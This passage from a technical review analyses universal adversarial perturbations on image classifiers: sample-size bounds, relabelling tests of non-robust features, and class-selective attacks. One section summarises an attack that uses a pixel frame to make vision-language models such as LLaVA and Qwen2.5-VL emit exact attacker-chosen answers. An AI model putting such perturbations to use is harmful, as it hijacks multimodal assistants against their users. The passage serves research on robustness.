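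For λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, that is a third of the images, and for λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, only about 6%. The result applies to a subspace of the k leading directions, which captures more of each gradient than one direction can.

They then turn alignment into a fooling rate for classifiers with two classes. They divide the classifier's score for an image by the length of its gradient, which for a linear classifier gives the distance to the decision boundary. If the gradient changes slowly from point to point, then for each image where this ratio is below a fixed fraction of ε, some step of length ε within the subspace changes the label. The exceptions are images whose gradients are very weak or lie mostly outside the subspace. But the attacker may need a different step for each image. Even with k = 1, some images may require adding v and others subtracting it, so the guarantee does not quite cover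 a single fixed pattern.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove this for the exact subspace, computed over the whole distribution of images. In their experiments, they estimated the leading direction from 1,000 examples, for a small network that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights and for two networks with simulated data. The fooling rates on separate test data stayed above the predicted minimum. They do not bound the error from using a sample.

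Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, supply one. Their method takes the directions uᵢ from single-image perturbations of K images and uses the leading singular vector v̂ of that smaller matrix. They prove that v̂ lies within a distance τ/g of the true v, up to sign, with some constant probability, if

K ≥ C · log d / (λτ²)

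Here d is the number of pixel values and C is an unspecified constant. The number g measures how much better the leading direction is than the next-best perpendicular one: the second-largest eigenvalue (the average squared cosine for that second direction) must be smaller than λ by at least the fraction g, and τ must be smaller than g. The images must also be drawn independently from the distribution on which the attacker will use the pattern. A probability closer to 1 requires only a few more images.

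The formula does not include the number of classes or the size of the full dataset. The number of pixels has little effect: an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the bound is only about 50% higher. The main factor is 1/λ, much as it was 1/ρ in the linear illustration.

The bound is too loose to predict a number like 16 or 64. If C is 1, λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.25, it requires about 1,900 ImageNet images, and with g = 0.5, v̂ could still be 29 degrees from v. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they needed far fewer images in practice. One reason may be that a rough estimate is good enough, since a vector 29 degrees from v has a cosine of 0.87 with it. The proof also covers the ordinary ℓ2 singular vector of single-image perturbations, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets used other norms and hidden-layer Jacobians, and no theorem supports their result with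 16 images.

In the experiments, perturbations computed from 64 ImageNet images did as well as those from 128 or 1,024 on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, 100 images did as well as 10,000. But a method can need few images and still produce weak perturbations. At 14% of the norm of an average image, the perturbations from these experiments fooled the ImageNet networks on 24% to 38% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about equally well with the same 64 images, but with 10,000 images and a tighter limit on perturbation size, it had fooled VGG-16 on 90%.

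Their theory of the fooling rate has the same weakness. It assumes that if a single-image perturbation changes an image's label, any other pattern with at least as large a component along it will too. Even under this assumption, the guaranteed fooling rate is below λ if the single-image attack always succeeds, so the guarantee is useful only when λ is close to 1 (or, in a version for several directions, when a few directions dominate). The proof also lets the pattern's sign differ between images. If the sign is fixed, the better of the two choices is guaranteed only half that rate. Sampling is therefore better understood than why a single leading direction fools as many images as it does, which is still partly an empirical question.

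### Ten to fifty images for image-and-text models

A more recent experiment, in *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much stronger dependence on the size of a small base set. It tested models that take a picture and a written prompt and answer in words. The goal was a single perturbation that would force a different chosen answer for each kind of picture, such as one for every truck and another for every mountain. A trial succeeded only if the model's output matched the chosen text exactly. The perturbation occupied either a frame six pixels wide or four small corner patches. Pixels in that region could change freely, so the perturbation was not a faint pattern with a small norm.

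The base set ranged from 10 to 50 ImageNet images for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. With 10 images, the success rate on the base images was 100% for all three models, and with larger sets it never fell below 92% for the frame. The table gives the frame's success rates on new images in per cent.

| Base images | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 85 | 65 |
| 20 | 53 | 63 | 98 |
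| 30 | 58 | 85 | 90 |
| 40 | 83 | 95 | 100 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

Li and colleagues describe a fixed test set of 20 images, but 20 images can't give a rate of 53% or 98%. The reported rates fit 40 images, which would be 20 for each of two classes, and the base-set sizes are probably also per class. With 40 test images, a rate of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Qwen's drop from 85% to 63% and its return to 85% may be due more to the particular images and runs than to the size of the base set. LLaVA's rise from 10% to 95% is far too large to be chance.

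One possible reason LLaVA needed so many more images than VGG-19 is that the attacks had different aims. A perturbation that disturbs a layer succeeds if the label changes at all, whereas Li and colleagues required exact words, and different words for each class. In their account, the perturbation moves all images to the same distant region of feature space, and the differences between classes then lead to different answers. A few images might be enough to find the common shift, while producing the different answers would need examples of each class. This reading is plausible, but they did not measure how many images each effect requires.

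The aim can't fully explain the gap. Qwen reached 85% with 10 base images, while LLaVA reached 10% with the same aim and frame. The 2016 algorithm also counted any wrong label as success, yet it needed thousands of images. The studies differ in network, budget, search method and measure of success, so the published numbers are not enough to attribute the gap to any one of these.

The search method may matter as much as the aim. When one singular value stands out, the leading singular vector is unique up to its sign and changes little if the attacker swaps a few images. In a frame of 7,056 pixels, a great many patterns can work perfectly on 10 or 20 images, and fitting those images alone does not favour patterns that also work on others. One would expect such a search to overfit, as it did on LLaVA, with 100% success on the base images and 10% on new ones. But a larger frame reduced overfitting,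 although this explanation predicts the opposite. When Li and colleagues widened the frame from six to eight pixels in a test with four target answers, LLaVA's success on the base images fell from 97% to 94%, while its success on new images rose from 64% to 93%.

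## Do universal perturbations carry non-robust features?

A universal perturbation computed from a small base set can fool a network on tens of thousands of new images, so it must exploit something general, though this may have nothing to do with the real classes. In 2021 Park and colleagues applied the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues and found that a new classifier learns something about the real classes from universal perturbations, but far less than from single-image perturbations.

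### The relabelling test

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones. They gave each training image a single-image perturbation towards a random class and relabelled it as that class. The new classifiers got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% of the Restricted ImageNet test images right, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training.

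Because the targets are random, nothing in the original photographs predicts the new labels. A classifier that used only the photographs would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. To do better, a classifier has to learn features of the perturbations that predict the label t. The test images contain no perturbations, so these features must also occur in normal images and predict the correct class there.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this argument for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly at right angles to one another. The first network then classifies an image z by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, z⟩, where w is a weighted sum of the training images, with a minus sign for those of class −1. The new network, trained on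 the relabelled images, uses the sign of

(weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ over the training images) + ε · ⟨w, z⟩ / ‖w‖

where tₙ is the random target of image n. The first term comes from the photographs, and its random signs largely cancel. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the first network's decision. For a test image that correlates weakly with all the training images, the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the training set grows, but the second only in proportion to 1/√N. With enough images, the perturbations therefore determine the answer. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

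This proof requires a much smaller budget than attackers normally use. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, by the same researchers (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes that restriction and the one on right angles, but assumes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. Both results concern shallow networks, so they explain how the test can work but do not predict what a deep network will score.

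### What critics of the test found

Robust feature leakage could produce some of the accuracy, because a perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature without creating it. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), a published comment on the original study. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that it can give a small amount of test accuracy when the targets are random.

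They had also run a version in which leakage should help little. They gave all images of one class the same new label, for example labelling every dog as a cat, instead of picking targets at random. The visible content of a training image then predicts its new label perfectly, but the same prediction is wrong on normal test images. A classifier that relied on robust features would call real dogs cats and score below chance. The new classifiers scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 with a different network and got 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with one target per class. The main finding for single-image perturbations therefore does not depend on leakage.

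Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), points out that a feature can meet the formal definition of useful and non-robust even if its fragile part has no connection to the class. Suppose a network computes a "cat" score by adding a measure of pointed ears to the output of a stripe detector that is unrelated to cats. The score is useful because of the ears, and non-robust because an attacker can add faint stripes that outweigh them. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but reply that their experiment excludes such features, because a classifier trained on the stripes would learn "stripes mean cat" and fail on real cats. That reply works when the new classifier scores 63%, but with universal perturbations it scores 23%, so most of a perturbation's effect on the original network could come from features of this kind.

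Preetum Nakkiran showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some perturbations contain no features that help a classifier generalise. He designed single-image perturbations to fool one network without transferring to others, and a classifier trained on them did not generalise. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that non-robust features are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable, not that all adversarial examples exploit them. Fooling a network therefore does not show that a perturbation contains real class information, and researchers have to test universal perturbations for it separately.

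In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features work well for classifiers trained on labels but poorly for methods that learn from images without labels, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Robust features remained useful across the methods. They therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training, which weakens the idea that these features are a basic property of the images. This does not affect the comparison between single-image and universal perturbations, since both sides use ordinary training on labels. The wider dispute has continued, for example in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

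### The test with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues used ten broad classes, each made up of six ImageNet classes: dogs, birds, insects, monkeys, cars, felines, trucks, fruit, fungi and boats. Their ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, got 95.7% of normal test images right. They built one training set with single-image perturbations and another with universal ones, and trained new ResNet-18 networks on each. They tried several learning rates and batch sizes and reported the best result. The table gives the perturbation-only accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 10%.

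| Images and budget | Single-image perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet groups, ℓ2 budget 6.0 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| Ten ImageNet groups, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 78.7 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

In the first row, single-image perturbations bring the new classifier 64.5 points above chance and universal ones 13.2 points, about a fifth as much. The gap is similar under the other norm and on the other dataset, so it isn't specific to one set-up. Park and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations use non-robust features, but carry a much weaker signal than single-image perturbations.

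They had to adapt the procedure in two ways. They added the same universal perturbation to a batch of images, because computing a separate one for each image would have taken too much computation. They also had to filter the images, because a universal perturbation fooled the network on only some of the training images, while single-image perturbations with this budget succeeded on all of them. They kept only the images that the network assigned to t after adding the universal perturbation, and cut the single-image set to match. They also balanced the retained images so that the original class gave no information about the new label.

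The filter could still let in some robust signal. When added to photographs of cars, for example, a "truck" pattern may succeed mostly on those that already look a little like trucks, and balancing the classes does not remove this bias. A new classifier could then learn something true about trucks from the photographs themselves. The single-image set needed no such selection, so this effect would raise only the universal figure, and the true gap might be slightly wider than the table shows.

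### How much of the 23% could be leakage

A result as close to chance as 23.2% needs stronger safeguards against leakage of robust features than one of 74%. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with random, untrained feature layers and a trained final layer exceeds 30%. Crude features are therefore enough to beat 23.2%, and weak traces of robust features might be enough to reach it.

They ran two checks with ℓ∞ perturbations, where the accuracy to explain is 26.5%. The first shifted every label to the next class in a cycle, so that robust features pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached up to 19.1%. A classifier that had learned only from robust features should have scored below 10%, so this is good evidence that some of the signal comes from non-robust features. The result doesn't show their exact share, because the drop from 26.5% to 19.1% combines the loss of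 any helpful leakage from robust features with the harm those features can do when they are misleading.

For the other check, Park and colleagues adapted a method of Goh's. They trained only a linear classifier on the perturbed images, rather than a whole network, using features from networks already trained on normal images. Accuracy on normal test images was 36.9% with features from an ordinary network, 35.0% with those from an ordinary network trained from a different random start, 26.4% with those from a VGG16 (a different architecture), and 22.3% with those from a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

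The last figure estimates the accuracy achievable from robust features alone. It is 12.3 points above chance, compared with 16.5 points for the network trained from scratch, so leakage could explain up to three quarters of the above-chance accuracy. That share is probably too high. The robust network classifies 87.6% of normal images correctly but only 59.2% under attack, which suggests that it still uses some fragile features. On the other hand, its features are worse in general than those of the ordinary network, which would lower its score regardless of what the perturbations contained. Park and colleagues claim only that leakage occurs and cannot account for all of the signal, and their figures support this.

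Another experiment tested whether a robust network responds to a universal perturbation. If a "bird" pattern worked mainly by slightly strengthening robust features, making it much larger should strengthen them a lot, and a robust network should start classifying images as birds. Scaling the pattern up raised its success rate on the ordinary network and on a second one trained separately, but the robust network did not respond at any scale tested. A universal pattern computed on the robust network itself, with an ℓ2 norm of 30 (five times the usual budget), did fool it. That pattern also fooled the ordinary network, even when scaled down.

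The scaling test shows that the pattern fools ordinary networks mostly through features that the robust network does not respond to. It is weaker evidence about the 23.2% accuracy, for which the shifted labels are the better check. A new classifier might learn from a small robust trace that contributes almost nothing to the attack, and that trace could be too faint or distorted for the robust network to recognise even when scaled up.

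### What the new classifier learns and what the patterns contain

The conclusion is about what the patterns contain, but the 23.2% measures what one network learned from a training set. If the training set offers an easier way to get the labels right, the network may learn that instead of what the patterns contain.

Each image in the single-image set has its own perturbation, while all the images in a batch share one in the universal set. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, so the 60 classes that Park and colleagues used give nearly 80,000 images. If they built the universal set with the same batch sizes they used when computing universal perturbations, 128 or 256, it would contain only 300 to 600 different perturbations, or 30 to 60 for each target class.

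Suppose each "bird" pattern contains a faint bird's head and a patch of arbitrary texture. Both appear in every training image with that pattern, and both predict the label perfectly. If the texture is easier to detect, the new classifier may rely on it instead of the head. It will then fail on real birds, even though the pattern contained a real feature of birds. With tens of thousands of different perturbations, this shortcut is harder to find, because the "bird" perturbations may have little in common apart from the features that make a network classify an image as a bird.

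The original network shows how little the training set settles. Because of the filter, it assigns every retained image to its new label, at least before the random crops and colour changes used in training. It also gets 95.7% of normal images right. A classifier that is nearly perfect on the test is therefore consistent with the relabelled images, and so is one that scores 23.2%. Which of them training arrives at depends on the optimiser and the architecture as well as on the patterns. (Consistency alone does not prove that the patterns contain useful features, since the network that Nakkiran attacked would also have agreed with all his new labels.)

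The linear classifier results are direct evidence that training from scratch misses part of the signal. A linear classifier using features from a separately trained network reached 35.0% accuracy after training on the same kind of relabelled images, compared with 26.5% for the network that had to learn its own features. A linear classifier on fixed features can't build a detector for an arbitrary texture, so it has fewer shortcuts. But those features came from normal, correctly labelled images, and the classifier only had to learn from the relabelled images which features go with which class. The 35.0% is therefore not a clean measure of the patterns' content either. Park and colleagues give no such figures for single-image perturbations, so it is unclear whether the gap between universal and single-image perturbations would narrow under this measure.

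The score can depend heavily on the base images. In a 2024 experiment, Kumano and colleagues computed ℓ2 perturbations on random noise instead of CIFAR-10 photographs and ran the same test. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 10.2%, which is chance. With noise images, accuracy was still about 28% on handwritten digits and about 30% on pictures of clothing. The researchers suggest that the CIFAR-10 classifier could not extract features from noise that also work on photographs. The perturbations themselves may also differ, because a network's gradient at a noise image differs from its gradient at a photograph. Under either explanation, the chance-level score with noise images does not show that attacks on that network exploit no real features.

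To address the problem of repetition, Park and colleagues increased the number of distinct universal perturbations, but accuracy rose only marginally and the overall trends did not change. Making the patterns look more varied also had little effect. They also trained with random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, because without these the new networks overfitted the relabelled images.

This control makes it less likely that the network simply memorises a few exact patterns, but the network could still learn a shortcut. The paper does not report how many perturbations the control used or how large the gain was. More importantly, the universal perturbations for one class look alike, even when the search starts from different points. If they all contain the same arbitrary texture, the network can use that texture as a shortcut whether there are fifty patterns or a thousand. Random crops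 do not prevent this, since a texture remains detectable when it moves. A stronger control, which the paper does not report, would add each of a few hundred single-image perturbations to a whole batch of images labelled t. The perturbations need not fool the original network on those images, because the test only requires the pattern and the label to occur together. If accuracy stayed near 74%, repetition would not be the cause of the low universal score. If it fell to around 23%, the comparison would provide little evidence about universality.

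Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy already drops when each perturbation has to work on only two images. The similarity of the patterns is itself a finding. If all universal perturbations for "bird" are much alike, together they contain less varied information than thousands of single-image perturbations, even if each universal one contains more than a single-image one does. The evidence better supports the claim that the signal is weaker in the universal set as a whole than the claim that it is weaker in each pattern.

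Two models by Kumano and colleagues suggest where the loss might come from. In the first, the perturbation towards class +1 is ε · w/‖w‖ for every image, so every single-image perturbation is already universal and sharing one pattern loses nothing. The loss in deep networks must therefore depend on something this model leaves out. In the later model, a perturbation is still close to a weighted sum of all the training images, but images that resemble the one under attack get larger weights. The perturbation for a photograph of a small brown bird would contain more of other small brown objects. A pattern shared by many photographs has to average over these weights, which would remove much of the variety. Neither paper studies universal perturbations, and the second model covers only low-level features, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

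### Recognisable patterns with little to teach

The low accuracy is surprising because universal perturbations look much more meaningful than single-image ones. When Park and colleagues magnified the single-image perturbations, a person could not tell which class they targeted. The universal ones showed dog and cat heads, birds, insects, mushrooms and the outlines of cars and trucks. On a network trained on the 60 finer classes, the patterns for individual kinds of bird included the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich.

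A pattern can look like a bird to people while the network responds to some other part of it. To test whether the network responds to the recognisable parts, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each pattern and measured the success rate of each patch on its own. For ℓ2 perturbations they first scaled the patches to the same norm, since a patch might otherwise succeed more often merely because its norm was larger. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class, a property they call semantic locality. They judged the likeness by eye, without independent viewers, but the examples are clear enough that this is a minor weakness.

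The less recognisable regions of an ℓ∞ perturbation do little alone but help in combination with the rest. When the researchers blanked them out, or replaced them with copies of the most effective patches, the success rate fell. The visible bird's head is therefore the main part of the signal, but not all of it.

Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted across the image. Park and colleagues tested this on 256 images, shifting the perturbations in steps of four pixels and wrapping them around at the edges. They give a short argument for why the effect should survive. If an image x is shifted a few pixels to the left, it is still a natural image, so a universal perturbation δ should work on it. Shifting the perturbed image back to the right gives the original x plus a right-shifted δ. A network that is largely unaffected by shifts gives the same answer for both perturbed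 images, so the shifted δ works on x too. The argument fails for a single-image perturbation, which need not work on the shifted x.

In the relabelling test, patterns made of local shapes that work anywhere in a picture were worse training data. This is surprising because people also recognise objects by local shapes and wherever they appear. These properties might contribute to a shortcut, if there is one. A conspicuous shape that recurs in every "bird" pattern and survives cropping is easy for a network to learn in that exact form, which real birds seldom match.

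The visible shapes also complicate a common account of non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the 2019 results, calls these features non-robust in the sense that people cannot recognise them, though they are useful for prediction and do not result from overfitting. But the formal definition concerns only whether a small perturbation can break the link between feature and label, so a faint bird's head can meet it and still be visible once magnified. In the scaling test, the robust network did not respond to even the most recognisable patches at any scale, which suggests that a cue people recognise as a bird can still be non-robust.

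How a universal perturbation looks also depends on how the network was trained. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared two networks that recognise letters of the alphabet. One was trained only on pictures of letters, and the other was trained on ImageNet and then adapted to letters. They trained a separate network to generate a targeted universal perturbation for each. The pattern for the letters-only network showed the edges of an "A". The pattern for the adapted network looked like noise, yet that network classified the pattern alone as an "A" with 100% confidence. The adapted network was also far more vulnerable to small single-image perturbations, which cut its accuracy to 2.9% but left the letters-only network at 99.9%.

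Zhang and colleagues take the noise-like pattern as a sign that the adapted network relies on non-robust features. Their evidence shows what the network responds to, but they did not run the relabelling test, so it is still unknown whether a new classifier could learn anything about real letters from the pattern. A noise-like pattern could consist of predictive features or of the kind of quirk that Nakkiran exploited, and it is impossible to tell which by looking at it.

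## From one image to random pairs to larger and more varied sets

Park and colleagues also ran the relabelling test on cases between single-image perturbations, which scored 74.5%, and universal ones, which scored 23.2%. They kept the ten ImageNet groups, the ResNet-18 and the ℓ2 budget of 6.0, but varied the number of images that share a perturbation. In effect, they split the training photographs into random groups of K images and computed one perturbation for each group, towards a single class.

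### Perturbation-only accuracy at each size

| K | Perturbation-only accuracy (%) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8 | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1 | 9.1 |

Accuracy falls unevenly as K grows. It drops 17 points from one image to two, then hardly changes between K = 2 and K = 8, where groups of four even scored higher than pairs. It drops another 36 points between K = 8 and K = 32 and then nearly levels off. The linear illustration with shared and private directions has no plateau between K = 2 and K = 8, because its effect on the base images falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly after that.

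The rise from 57.1% to 61.3% may mean little. The ten groups have 3,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The choice of test images would not explain a four-point rise, but retraining the network from a different random start can also change the score, and the paper gives only one figure for each K, with no measure of spread. It is safest to treat the scores for K from 2 to 8 as flat.

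Differences in training settings complicate the comparison slightly. For their main results, Park and colleagues tried twelve combinations of learning rate, batch size and schedule, and reported the best. For the series over K, they used a single combination. The score for K = 1 is identical to the tuned result for single-image perturbations, so it is probably the same result reused. If so, only the first row benefited from tuning. For universal perturbations, the tuned score is 23.2%, four points above the untuned 19.1% for K = 256. An advantage of that size cannot account for a 17-point drop, let alone the fall to 21.8%. The fixed combination also differs from the best one for single-image perturbations only in its batch size, 256 instead of 128.

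The number of different perturbations also falls as K grows, from almost 40,000 for pairs to about 5,000 for groups of 16 and 300 for groups of 256. Repetition could therefore lower the scores when K is large, but the scores fall most steeply while there are still thousands of different perturbations.

In the series of patterns for "bird", Park and colleagues could see recognisable shapes clearly only from about K = 64, by which point most of the useful signal had gone. They suggest a possible trade-off between how meaningful a perturbation looks and how much a new classifier can learn from it, but say its exact nature isn't obvious. The trade-off can't be a simple exchange, because at K = 32 the patterns are poor on both counts. A shortcut based on one conspicuous shape could keep scores low at K = 64 and above, but it doesn't explain the earlier fall, unless the network can detect the shape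 well before a person can.

### The random-pair test

The drop from one image to two is the cleanest result in the series, since adding one image is the smallest change from a single-image attack. The obvious explanation is that the two images have to share the perturbation budget. If each gets half, a pair at ε = 6.0 should be about as effective as single images at ε = 3.0.

Park and colleagues tested this by computing single-image perturbations with the smaller budget and training a new classifier on them. The classifier reached 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for the pairs. Halving the budget did not lower the single-image score, which was 74.5% with the full budget.

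Dividing ε by two is a pessimistic way to split an ℓ2 budget. Suppose that the best directions for the two images are at right angles. A perturbation halfway between them, with a length of 6.0, has a component of 6/√2 ≈ 4.2 along each. More generally, if c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, each image gets

6 · √((1 + c)/2)

When the directions coincide, both images get the full 6.0. The share falls to 3.0 only when the directions are 120 degrees apart (c = −0.5), which would be surprising for two images with the same target class. Nobody has reported the single-image accuracy at 4.2, but it is about 75% on either side of that value, and there is no reason to expect an 18-point dip there. Neither way of splitting the budget explains the result for pairs.

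Budget sharing could partly explain the second drop in the table, between K = 8 and K = 32, even though it does not explain the first. This leaves the question more open for larger groups than Park and colleagues suggest when they call budget sharing an unlikely explanation for the series as a whole. With 16 images at right angles, each would get a budget of 6/√16 = 1.5, and with 32 about 1.1, well below the smallest budget they tried on single images. A new classifier might learn much less from a single-image perturbation that weak. Running the single-image attack at budgets of 1.5 and 1.0 would test this.

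The researchers conjecture that the images interfere with one another. A network's response to a small change depends on the rest of the picture. For example, brightening a row of pixels might strengthen the evidence for "bird" in a photograph of a dog by completing a faint texture already there, but do nothing in a photograph of a lorry. A single-image attack can exploit any feature of its photograph, while an attack on a pair has to find changes that work in both images. The changes that do may involve different features, not just weaker versions of the same ones. The researchers conclude that jointly computed perturbations are fundamentally different from single-image ones.

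That is a strong conclusion to draw from one comparison, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of gradient steps. The single-image perturbations came from 10 steps, while the universal ones came from up to 100 passes through the base set, which for a pair means up to 100 steps. A longer search may fit a perturbation more closely to the quirks of the attacked network, which would make it worse training material even without a second image. Running the single-image attack for 100 steps would settle this and take little compute.

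The interference conjecture predicts that similar images should interfere less, while budget splitting does not. One could test this by computing perturbations for increasingly similar pairs, such as a dog and a lorry, a dog and a cat, two terriers, and two crops of the same photograph. If the conjecture is right, accuracy should rise from about 57% towards 75% as the two images become more alike. If it stays at 57% even for two crops, the second image's contents do not explain the difference.

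Another experiment would separate the effect of the joint search from the effect of sharing a pattern. It would compute a perturbation for each photograph separately, add the two, scale the sum down to a norm of 6.0, and apply it to both photographs. The sum would combine the changes found for each photograph, but none would have been selected for working on both. A score near 75% would suggest that the joint search caused the loss, while a score near 57% would mean that a new classifier learns less whenever half of a pattern was made for another photograph. The paper reports neither experiment.

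### One class, one breed, one photograph

Park and colleagues varied how similar the base images were, but used large sets rather than pairs. They compared universal perturbations computed over random images with those computed over images of one class, such as dogs, and over images of one subclass, such as terriers.

| Images in the base set | Perturbation-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 23.2 |
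| One class | 23.9 |
| One subclass | 27.1 |

The gain from restricting the set to one class is within the error of the test. The gain from restricting it to one subclass is about four points, too large to be explained by the choice of test images. There are 60 subclasses and only ten classes, so computing perturbations for each subclass could easily produce a larger collection of different patterns, which may explain the gain. The paper does not give the numbers. The researchers call the improvement modest.

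Compared with the first table, these results indicate that the number of images matters far more than their variety. Random pairs reached 57.1%, and nine out of ten of them mix two of the ten groups, such as a mushroom and a boat. A large set of terriers reached 27.1%. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but 30 points is a wide margin.

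This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the interference conjecture. If images interfere because they contain different non-robust features, terrier images should interfere with each other much less than random images do. Either the conjecture is wrong, or a single-image attack exploits features so specific to the photograph, including its lighting and background, that two terrier images share hardly more of them than a terrier image and a boat image. The results so far don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has published a test with a small base set of very similar images.

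Park and colleagues also tried the limiting case, a base set with no variety of subject, by using K altered copies of a single photograph. The resulting patterns had visual characteristics similar to those of ordinary universal perturbations, but fainter. Recognisable shapes therefore do not need a variety of subjects. They may arise because the pattern has to keep working when the image under it changes, and a pattern that depends on the exact position of an edge fails when the edge moves.

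The paper adds that these perturbations are transferable, but less so than those made from different images. It gives no figures and does not say whether it means transfer to other images or to other models. Elsewhere it uses the word for other models, which favours that reading. Only transfer to other images would show that one photograph can partly replace a base set. The paper also does not report a perturbation-only accuracy for these patterns, which would have been the most useful number because it would show whether the signal disappears when only the number of copies grows.

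*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes a later, loosely comparable attack that works without the original training data and optimises over "semantic samples". The attack performed relatively poorly with one such sample, and the main experiments used ten. The paper attributes the poor result to an unbalanced random selection of 1,000 images in the tuning experiment, so the result is thin evidence that one sample is too few.

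### Perturbations meant for some classes only

An attacker may want a classifier to fail on a few chosen classes and behave normally on the rest, because a system that gets everything wrong attracts attention. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found in *CD-UAP* that using a base set with only the chosen classes doesn't achieve this.

They attacked a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. They chose the first five classes on the list: apples, aquarium fish, babies, bears and beavers. Before the attack, the network correctly classified 65.2% of the test images in those classes and 70.4% in the other 95.

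| Base set | Drop on the five chosen classes (points) | Drop on the other 95 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen classes | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| All classes, half of each batch from the chosen ones | 48.8 | 17.3 |
| All classes in their natural proportions | 8.0 | 1.8 |

When the base set contained only the five chosen classes, accuracy fell to 2.0% on those five and to 16.8% on the other 95, where the model misclassified about three quarters of the images it had previously classified correctly. In a similar run on CIFAR-10, with five of the ten classes in the base set, accuracy fell by 87.0 points on those five and by 69.4 on the others. Zhang and colleagues do not address the theoretical reason. The likely reason is that the perturbation relies on directions shared by many images, as the attacks with small random samples already did.

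To limit the damage to other classes, the attacker has to include images from them and add a separate loss that penalises changes to their predicted labels. This works only if both kinds of image have comparable weight. In natural proportions, there are 19 images from other classes for every image from the chosen classes, and the perturbation ends up doing almost nothing. Filling half of each batch with the chosen classes restores the balance, but the effect on those classes falls from 63.2 to 48.8 points. Patterns that affect only five classes therefore exist, but they are weaker than those that affect nearly all classes.

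The same work gives some evidence on the effect of variety when the number of classes is fixed. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as fish or household furniture. The researchers attacked each superclass in turn, and accuracy on the chosen classes fell by an average of 51.5 points for the ResNet-56, or 73% of the accuracy before the attack. The corresponding attack on the five unrelated classes from apples to beavers removed 75% of the accuracy, and an attack on another arbitrary five removed 68%. As far as these three figures can show, five related classes are no easier to attack together than five unrelated ones. Results varied a good deal between superclasses. The attack on natural outdoor scenes lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on those classes and 12.1 points on the others, while the attack on flowers was barely selective, with drops of 30.8 and 24.2 points.

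Attacking two superclasses at once was harder than attacking one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety among the chosen classes, but two superclasses also contain ten classes instead of five. The average drop was about 45 points for pairs of superclasses and about 40 for two arbitrary sets of ten classes, so similarity among the classes helped a little, but the number of classes seems to matter at least as much.

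They also attacked three classes of aircraft on an ImageNet ResNet-50 using only 100 images per class, less than a tenth of those available. The drop on aircraft was 52.0 points, compared with 65.3 with all the data. The true gap could be several points larger or smaller, because the three classes have only 150 validation images in total.

The spillover also occurs in targeted attacks. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to make a network classify one source class as one chosen label, for example "turn right" signs as "turn left". A perturbation computed only on the source class often made the network assign the chosen label to images of other classes too. After the researchers balanced the batches and penalised changes to other classes, two ImageNet networks still assigned the chosen label to 14% and 17% of the other images, and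 to about 73% of the source-class images.

#### One perturbation for each class

Other researchers compute a separate perturbation for each class without trying to leave the other classes unaffected. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) groups this with the selective attacks, although their aims differ. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that a perturbation computed for one class alone is still very effective against the others, but they give no figure.

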